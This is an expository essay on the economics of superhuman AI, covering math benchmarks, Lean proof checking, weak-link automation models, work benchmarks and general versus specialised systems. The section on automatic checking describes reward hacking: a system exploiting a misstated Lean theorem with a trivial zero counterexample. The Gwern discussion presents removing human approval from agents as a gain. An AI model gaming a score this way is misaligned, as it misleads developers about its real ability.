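The human baselines for labeling photographs rest on much less data than those for chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its untrained level from five volunteers who scored between 74% and 89%, and its trained level from one person who mislabeled 5.1% of the images. A machine with an error rate of 4.5% passed that person in 2015. People don't spend their lives training to label photographs, so a machine has a narrower range of human skill to cross than in chess. The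 estimates are better evidence that machines can pass human level than of how long they take to do so at other tasks.

Customer demand for superhuman play had little to do with this progress. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time in 1951, and ImageNet had a yearly research contest. According to Engadget's *AIs are better gamers than us, but that’s OK*, the draughts program Chinook began at the University of Alberta, and IBM quickly retired Deep Blue after its victory. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players and described possible uses of the techniques in drug research, weather forecasting and factory management. Prestige and research were enough to take machines past the best players, but we can't tell from the games how much further customers'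 money would have taken them.

### Mathematics as a recent test

Mathematics is much broader than any game, and AI has recently improved at it very quickly. FrontierMath is a set of original math problems from Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, and often spent weeks turning their own research into a problem with a checkable answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an AI model submits a short program that produces its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

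When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. It reached 31% by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). It also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model.

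The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, leaving 43. A model that answered everything correctly might therefore have scored as little as 62% on the original version. But these errors can't explain why models in 2025 failed nearly all of the other 31 problems.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the company could see 28 of the 48 problems then in use, along with their solutions. This access probably isn't the main reason for the improvement either, because Anthropic had none and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

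Models may sometimes find the answer without using the mathematics the problem was supposed to require. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

Unsolved problems are a harder test, because a system must succeed where every mathematician who tried has failed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) introduces 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved only two of them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that another system resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or roughly $12,000 per success.

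### Why proofs are cheap to check

That run was affordable partly because no mathematician had to read hundreds of failed proofs. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel automatically checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and rejects bad proofs, much as AlphaEvolve's evaluator rejects slow programs. Developers can use the results to train the next model.

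A proof can be easy to check even when it was extremely hard to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it. Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis, but his draft takes much longer to check.

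Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean. A company that adopts a new strategy may need five years to find out whether it worked, and even then the result could be due to luck. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about which of two contracts is better. A developer can train a model to predict the lawyers' ratings and use it as an automatic judge, but it imitates human opinion and may miss what the lawyers miss.

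Training on human judgement can carry a system past human ability, because people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. A diner can tell that a meal is excellent without being able to cook it. AI models were also more persuasive than elite debaters, although no program can check an argument the way Lean checks a proof. But if judges can't tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, their ratings can't steer training towards the excellent work.

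### Where the money goes first

The cost of checking can matter as much as the value of the result. If training needs n attempts, each costing g to produce and k to check, the total cost is n(g + k). Suppose a developer needs a million attempts at 10 cents each. The total is $101,000 if a program checks each attempt for a tenth of a cent, but about $200 million if a lawyer charges $200 to review each one. The AI trained with lawyers' reviews would need a far larger market to be worth building, even if each customer valued it more.

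This helps explain why AI companies put so much effort into mathematics, even though few customers pay for theorems. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business press, describes mathematics as a way to avoid slow and expensive human checking. It also describes the hope of selling AI that can guarantee that a chip or aircraft software meets its specification. Publicity is probably another reason, as it was for games.

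The preference for tasks that a computer can check also affects the evidence about AI progress. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems includes only those with solutions a computer can verify. This makes it easy to test many models, but the results, like those for driving and algorithm design, aren't representative of all paid work.

Automatic checking also creates an incentive to exploit any flaw in the score. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless Lean version allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A system rewarded for proving or disproving the statement could earn the reward by disproving it with that one line of arithmetic. Training would make that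 kind of trick more likely, and the developer's score would rise without the system getting better at mathematics.

A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily be misled.

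Someone still has to confirm that the computer is checking the right statement, and this can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of an important kind of mathematical structure. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

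## Why is outperforming people at single tasks not enough for whole jobs?

A job usually combines tasks that machines do well with tasks they do badly, and the result may be worthless if any task fails. The task done worst, or weak link, then limits the value of the whole. This makes a single superhuman skill less valuable than it looks, but raises the reward for automating the tasks people still do.

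### Why the last step is worth the most

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in record cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. In the simplest version of this O-ring model, a piece of work has n steps, and its chance of success is

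Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where q₁ is the chance that the first step goes right, and so on.

Suppose a consultancy earns $100,000 for a market study, but only if all ten steps go right. The table gives the chance of success and the average fee.

| Reliability of the steps | Chance of success | Average fee |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.35 | $34,900 |
| One at 0.999, nine at 0.9 | 0.39 | $38,700 |
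| Nine at 0.999, one at 0.9 | 0.89 | $89,200 |
| All ten at 0.999 | 0.99 | $99,000 |

When all ten steps have a 0.9 chance of success, raising one of them to 0.999 adds only 0.04 to the chance that the whole study succeeds, or about $3,800 a study. Once the other nine steps are at 0.999, raising the tenth from 0.9 to 0.999 adds 0.10, or about $9,800.

Improving a step that is already excellent is worth very little by comparison. If one of the consultancy's ten steps succeeds with probability 0.999 and the other nine with probability 0.9, cutting the first step's error rate to a tenth raises the average fee by $35. A developer that already sells a superhuman tool for that step would gain far more by improving one of the other nine.

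The model is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody catches mistakes. If a colleague spotted every error and each step could be retried once, the reliability of each step would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and the whole study would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. Weak links therefore matter most in work where errors are hard to notice or too expensive to fix.

### What people do with the time they save

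A worker who no longer has to do one task can spend more time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add this to Kremer's model. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The qualities multiply, so a worker who divides the time equally produces (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines then do k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes

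θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The second part of the formula grows because the worker has more time for each remaining task. Imas calls this the focus effect in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and points out that output can rise even if the machines are somewhat worse than the worker was at the automated tasks.

Under the formula, a machine can do a task much worse than the worker did and still raise output. With ten tasks, automating one raises output if the machine achieves at least 39% of the worker's original quality. The threshold is 50% for automating five tasks and 77% for automating nine. These thresholds are correct only if the quality of the worker's remaining tasks rises in proportion to the time spent on them. That is optimistic, because a lawyer who spends twice as long on strategy rarely produces one twice as good.

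Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions from the model. Judging each task separately is misleading, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Automation may be worthwhile only if firms automate several tasks at once, so adoption can come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because good machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

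Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, agrees this could happen. A lawyer who no longer had to review documents could give clients more careful advice, and cheaper, better advice might attract more clients. But if demand doesn't grow, automating document review could leave less work and fewer lawyers.

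Imas adds that a company gains far more from automating a job's last task than from automating one task among many. Suppose a company pays 200 people $100,000 a year each to do the same job, and automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 20 equally long tasks, automating one frees time worth $1 million a year, and the investment takes ten years to pay off. If only one task is left and it fills the workers' whole day, automating it saves $20 million a year and pays off in six months.

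Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most attractive to automate. Imas compares long-distance truck driving, which is mostly one task, with management consulting, which combines at least seven or eight. This helps explain why investors have spent so much on driverless vehicles. A reader commented on the essay that consultants may become steadily more valuable until AI can do their last task, and then suddenly lose their jobs.

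### When a company gives AI a task that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make sense for a company to automate a step even when a machine does it neither better nor more cheaply than a person, though the O-ring model might suggest otherwise. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI can find the data, do the analysis and write the draft in one go, and the data scientist checks only the finished report. Demirer and colleagues call a sequence like this an AI chain.

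An example with invented numbers shows how a chain of steps done by AI can come to include one that a person does better. On each attempt, the AI has an 80% chance of success at the analysis and a 90% chance at the report. Every check takes an hour and catches every failure, and the AI tries again after each failure.

| Work the AI does | Average checking time |
|---|---|
| Analysis only | 75 minutes |
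| Report only | 67 minutes |
| Analysis and report | 83 minutes |

If the data scientist could do the analysis in 50 minutes, using AI for the analysis alone would waste time. But if the AI is already writing the report, giving it the analysis too adds only 17 minutes of checking and saves 50 minutes of work. This time saving depends on the final check catching mistakes in the analysis, which get harder to catch as the work gets longer.

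A small improvement in AI may also have no effect on how a company works until it makes automating a longer chain of steps worthwhile. The company may then automate several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why productivity growth is often slow after a new technology arrives and then speeds up.

They also tested the model's predictions on existing data about how people use AI at work. Companies tended to use AI for consecutive steps much more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were more likely to involve AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. When the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow, people used AI for fewer of them. A language model supplied the order of the tasks in one of the two main datasets, but the results were similar in the other, which used sequences documented by businesses. The findings are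 consistent with chaining but don't prove that it caused the patterns.

Chaining lowers the ability a system needs at each step, but someone still has to check the final output, which limits the value of superhuman speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking could be the last weak link, because even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight would limit how fast the rest could grow.

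### How much an unlimited supply of one skill is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one can't produce infinite output. When σ is 1 or more, making a single task infinitely productive is enough to make total output infinite.

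Suppose that a company has two equally costly tasks, writing software and deciding what the software should do, and that σ is one half. Output is then

Y = 1/(1/a + 1/b),

where a is the amount of software writing and b is the amount of deciding. If both start at 1, output is 0.5. Doubling a raises output by a third, multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%, and even an infinite amount of software writing only doubles it. Most of the possible gain comes from the early improvements, so a developer would earn little by making an already excellent programmer another hundred times faster.

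More generally, if a set of tasks accounts for a share s of total costs, unlimited productivity at those tasks multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is one half, this is 1/(1 − s). The table gives the result for three cost shares. Software is about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work that AI might do is a third.

| Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
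|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If programmers whose work AI had taken over moved to tasks that still needed people, output would rise further. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the direct gain from one kind of automation, but the economy could eventually gain more.

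Even a small gain for the economy can be very large for a company. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so a 2% increase would be worth about $600 billion a year. That is roughly eighteen times Anthropic's annual revenue, estimated by doubling its $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Customers would keep much of the gain, but weak links don't remove the incentive to automate software.

The estimates are very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace labour in general. They also cite computers, which improved enormously while their share of income in the American private sector fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the same explanation for why far better computers haven't made people proportionately richer. In an essay of the same name, Jones notes that a computer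 can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Past automation also suggests that extending machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. They define productivity growth as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain.

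### Will growth be slow?

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation helps people find new ideas, and these ideas lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have in the American private sector as a whole. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private sector's past pace | Computer industry's pace |
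|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that the model has been pushed beyond what it can describe, but the result still shows that weak links can delay very rapid growth without preventing it. In the slower simulation, the results are almost the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them. We could therefore learn little from decades of ordinary growth about whether any tasks are permanently beyond machines.

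The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed. In an abstract from February, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output in 2060 was 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March version. The share of tasks that machines do is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. If automation has spread at half the estimated rate, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

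Other critics expect AI to reach the weak links much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong incentives to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. He also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them, and let AI speed up its own development.

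The O-ring arithmetic supports Coey's first point. In the consultancy example, improving the tenth step is worth about two and a half times as much as improving the first, so developers should turn to the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where machines learn from data. Automation keeps spreading if every task is essential, but investment may concentrate on a few tasks with plenty of data if tasks can easily replace one another.

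But a strong incentive doesn't make a bottleneck easy to remove. Jones points out in slides that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 desert race for them, although the potential market was always obvious. Many of the remaining tasks are also hard to train AI for because nobody can score the results cheaply.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. It expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030 and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in Jones's newer work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

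The critics are right that a model fitted mostly to data from before modern AI could miss a sudden change. But the blog's forecast depends heavily on recent progress in software extending to physical work, and the blog gives less evidence for that extension than for the software progress. For the next few years, data on what happens when AI speeds up part of a job are a better guide than either forecast.

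### Software: much more code, somewhat more software

Programming is a good test because AI is very strong at it and companies keep detailed records of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

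This is roughly what the theory predicts if writing code is only part of making software. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time spent on a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can produce about 30% more releases in the same period.

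Unnecessary code may also explain part of the gap between activity and releases. Comparing releases with the 180% increase exaggerates the typical gap, because 180% is the largest effect on activity. The downloads suggest another weak link outside the company, since users have limited time to try new software. A 30% increase in releases is still valuable, so a developer of programming tools could make a good profit, but it should expect customers to ask next for help with testing and planning.

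### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Jones's slides, there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American radiologists had an average income of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and that there were a record 1,208 new training places in 2025.

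AI is clearly useful for reading scans. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

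The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In 2026 the researchers, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, reported on cancers that appeared between screenings, which may include some that the radiologists missed. The AI-supported group had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse.

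The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone. Screening is also one of the narrower parts of radiology, because the images are similar and the doctor looks for one disease. If a radiologist spent a third of the day reading scans and AI cut that time by 44%, it would free only about 15% of the day. Hospitals with long waiting lists could easily fill that time with other patients.

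Jones attributes the demand for radiologists to the variety of their work. Besides reading scans, they talk to other doctors and help decide on treatment, and these tasks become more valuable when reading scans gets faster. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a problem with an AI system built for one task, reading chest X-rays. When the system disagreed with a radiologist, the radiologist could only choose between the two answers, although discussing the case might have led to a better one.

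The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), doubts that listing a job's tasks is enough to judge whether AI can do the job. He knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, so tasks AI couldn't do seem unlikely to explain why their jobs were safe. He suggests that a job seems easy to divide into tasks only to people who don't know it well. A radiologist may do important work that nobody would think to list, such as noticing that a colleague has asked for the wrong scan.

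Radiology is also a poor test of weak links because patients aren't legally allowed to use AI in place of a human radiologist (West, 2025, *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*). Hospitals might therefore keep employing radiologists even if AI could do everything they do. Their rising pay shows that AI with a superhuman skill doesn't automatically replace a profession, but we can't tell how much of this is due to radiologists' other tasks and how much to the law.

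### Tests on whole pieces of work

Several tests now measure AI on longer pieces of work, which shows more directly how far it is from doing whole jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. The tasks took about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

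When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%, but the later scores are well above what such a model would normally get.

GDPval gives the model all the files and instructions it needs at the start. It doesn't test other parts of professionals' jobs, including finding out what the client wants, noticing that the instructions are wrong and revising the work over several weeks. Its average scores can also hide rare but serious errors, such as a legal brief that cites a case that doesn't exist.

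The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to what a customer would buy. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building designs and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

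The best system at first was an agent called Manus, which succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Both systems date from 2025, and newer models may do much better. The human standard is also demanding, because the sample included only freelancers who had finished the job to a client's satisfaction. The index leaves out projects that require working with the client or a team, and it contains a lot of visual design, at which language models were weak.

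GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different results at about the same time, and part of the reason may be that one failed step can ruin a whole project. A client can't use an animation with a good script if the file is corrupted. If a project had ten independent steps and the AI got each one right 69% of the time, it would complete about 2.5% of projects. Raising each step to 90% would raise that to 35%. A very low score on whole projects can therefore rise to a respectable one quite quickly if developers improve all the steps.

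METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do without help, measures the length of task a model can complete. People with relevant skills do each task, most of which involve software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures,

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

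In its first results, in March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its test tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably, so the current limit reflects the test as well as the models.

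A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on only about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, so a company that needs reliable work can't leave it alone for that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies that β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is about 1. If β were the same for the model with a 16-hour horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability would still have to check most of the model's work.

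METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and results that a program can usually score. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so an employee who already knew the company's software might finish much faster. A model can therefore do well on a task that takes a skilled outsider 16 hours and still struggle with a shorter one that depends on knowing what a colleague said last month.

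## Do the incentives favour one general system or many specialised ones?

An employer who wants AI to do a whole job could buy one system for all of it, or a separate system for each part and join them together. Either would meet AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI if it was good enough. Developers mostly train large general models, which spread the cost of training over thousands of uses, and then adapt them to particular products. Specialised systems still have an advantage where the data are unusual or the same task comes up billions of times.

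### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single machine mind pursuing its own goals that much early writing about advanced AI described. In Drexler's model, companies develop bounded services, such as translating documents or designing spacecraft. Each service takes a request, does the work and stops, and it can become far better than any person at its task. Together the services can cover all work, because one of them develops new services.

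Suppose a port wants to predict which of its cranes will break down, and no existing service does this. One AI system would interpret the request and ask the port's engineers questions. A second group of systems would propose a design, then train and test a model, and a third would monitor the model in use and upgrade it. The port would get a system that only predicts crane failures.

Customers would also need a way to find the right service among millions. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, so that each request goes to the nearest service. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already matches customers to products this way, with billions of items and customers. If no existing service is close enough, the request goes to a development service, which is slower and costs more.

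Drexler gives several reasons why building specialised services should be cheaper than building one general agent. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so developers can train systems for the two separately and at the same time. A translation service doesn't need the ability to train new AI. Developers can also reuse a well-tested part, such as a vision system, in many products. Customers pay for services, and no single service needs every ability. A general agent would need all the same abilities and the same coordination between them, so Drexler sees little reward for combining them in one system.

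In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander compares this to physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each outperforms the body at its own task.

Drexler also expects services to be easier to control. Developers can test each part on its own, limit the information it receives, and have independent systems check one another's work. He doesn't claim this would make AI safe. Criminals could use the services too, and several services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He also thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others prevent it, because so many people want to.

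The economic argument covers what customers buy but leaves out what is cheapest to produce. If training one system to do a thousand tasks costs less than training a thousand systems, developers have a reason to build the general one even if every customer uses it for only one task.

### What language models changed

In 2019, Drexler imagined specialised services running on specialised systems. By 2023, one model, GPT-4, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. That year, Drexler accepted that a single general technology could provide many services. He thought this significantly weakened, but didn't refute, his claim that a general system would be more complicated to build. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them.

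He still saw no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable set of task-focused agents. Developers were fitting general models to narrow roles with extra training or written instructions, which made the models cheaper or more reliable in those roles. He therefore thought the services model described the market well, even though the technology had surprised him.

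This defence works for products but not for the models underneath them. A bank may offer a chatbot that discusses only mortgages, although the underlying model can also write poetry and plan experiments. The bank has a good reason to keep its chatbot narrow, but the developer sells the same model to thousands of other customers and wants it to be good at their work too.

Drexler's own main example, translation, also supports the case for general models. He expected that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could improve translation. Someone translating a contract to build a chemical plant, for example, has to understand both contracts and chemical plants. If a narrow service needs broad knowledge to be excellent, competition to provide it pushes developers towards broader models.

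### The cost of one large model

A company has economies of scope when it can make several products together for less than it would cost to make them separately. Suppose that a general model costs $1 billion to train and a specialised model costs $5 million. The general model is cheaper if customers have more than 200 uses for AI. Specialised models would cost $500 million for 100 uses and $5 billion for 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the general model becomes cheaper relative to specialised ones whenever customers find another use for it.

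Running costs can reverse the result for a few enormous tasks, though general models still make sense for the very large number of small ones. If the general model costs 1 cent per request and a specialised one costs a tenth of a cent, the specialised model saves 0.9 cents per request and recovers its $5 million after about 556 million requests. A museum that translates 10,000 labels a year would need more than 55,000 years to reach that number, but a large search engine could reach it within a day.

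A specialised model may also depend on a general one. In 2023, researchers trained a small language model that beat Google's general model PaLM on a test of logical inference. The small model had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and PaLM had about 700 times as many. But the small model had learned partly from explanations that PaLM wrote. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of the present gap in quality, but it shows how a company can use an expensive general model to make a cheap specialised one.

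Buyers also have to make specialised tools work together. A law firm handling a merger might buy one tool to translate contracts, another to check them and a third to track deadlines. If the translator changes how it translates "completion date", the deadline tracker may miss the date. A firm with ten tools has 45 pairs that could be incompatible in this way. One general model that reads the whole file avoids most of these problems.

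Drexler answers that coordination is also a service. A coordinator would need ten connections instead of 45, and customers would see a single, smooth product. But the coordinator would have to understand a fair amount about translation, law and scheduling to pass on the right information, so it would itself be quite general.

Dividing work among AI systems doesn't always improve the result either. In the translation test by Briva-Iglesias and Dogru, professional raters usually preferred a single reasoning model to a team of AI agents with separate roles. The agents all used general models, so the test didn't measure the effect of specialised training.

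### Systems that act and systems that advise

Drexler's services are meant to be bounded, and many would only give advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the writer Gwern argues that such systems will lose to ones that can act for themselves. Whether a system can act for itself is a separate question from how many kinds of task it can do, as the table shows.

| | Gives advice | Takes action |
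|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | A program that predicts a protein's shape | A high-frequency trading program |
| Many kinds of task | A chatbot that answers questions | An AI agent that runs a research project |

The economic part of the argument is that people are slow, so requiring a person to approve every trade slows a trading program down. As the program improves, a company gains more by removing the person, and it may accept a program that is worse in other ways to do so. Gwern adds that customers want results; a traveller, for example, would rather be at the destination than get excellent driving directions.

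Chess teams made up of people and computers show how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

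Gwern also argues that agents can learn more efficiently. A medical trial that moves patients towards the more promising treatments can yield more information from the same number of patients than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, an AI system that chooses its next experiment, or which documents to examine closely, can get better answers from less data and computation. He concludes that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. He also offers a simple proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best adviser, because an agent can always choose only to give advice.

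The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. An agent that hasn't could place a disastrous order, which a system that only gives advice can't do. In 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty trading software. Gwern uses the case to show how hard it is for people to step in when fast systems go wrong, but it is also a reason for a company to keep some decisions slow. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the use of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

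The argument about learning is also weaker than it was in 2016. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything. Developers can therefore build a knowledgeable model first and teach it to act later, which makes agents easier to build because the hardest part is already done. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers are making their systems more agent-like because users want it.

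None of this proves that agents have to be general. A trading program acts on its own but can only trade. An exchange has fixed rules, though, while an agent that runs a project may have to deal with a late supplier, an angry customer and a change in the law in the same week. The more of a job a company hands over, the more kinds of problem the agent will meet, so in integrative work, demand for agents becomes demand for broadly capable ones.

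Slate Star Codex raises a related doubt about services. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people do them using common sense from many other areas. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a bounded service without having goals of its own. That may be right, but such a system would still be general, even if it isn't an agent.

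### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

More recently, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialisation. It proposes that researchers give up AGI as a goal and aim for AI that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. It would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new skill, not by how many skills it already has. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

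Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with a modern chess program. They say people seem general only because they don't notice the many things they can't do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no real brain has unlimited time or memory. The dispute is mostly about the word "general" and matters little to a company, which needs a system that can do the work its customers pay for.

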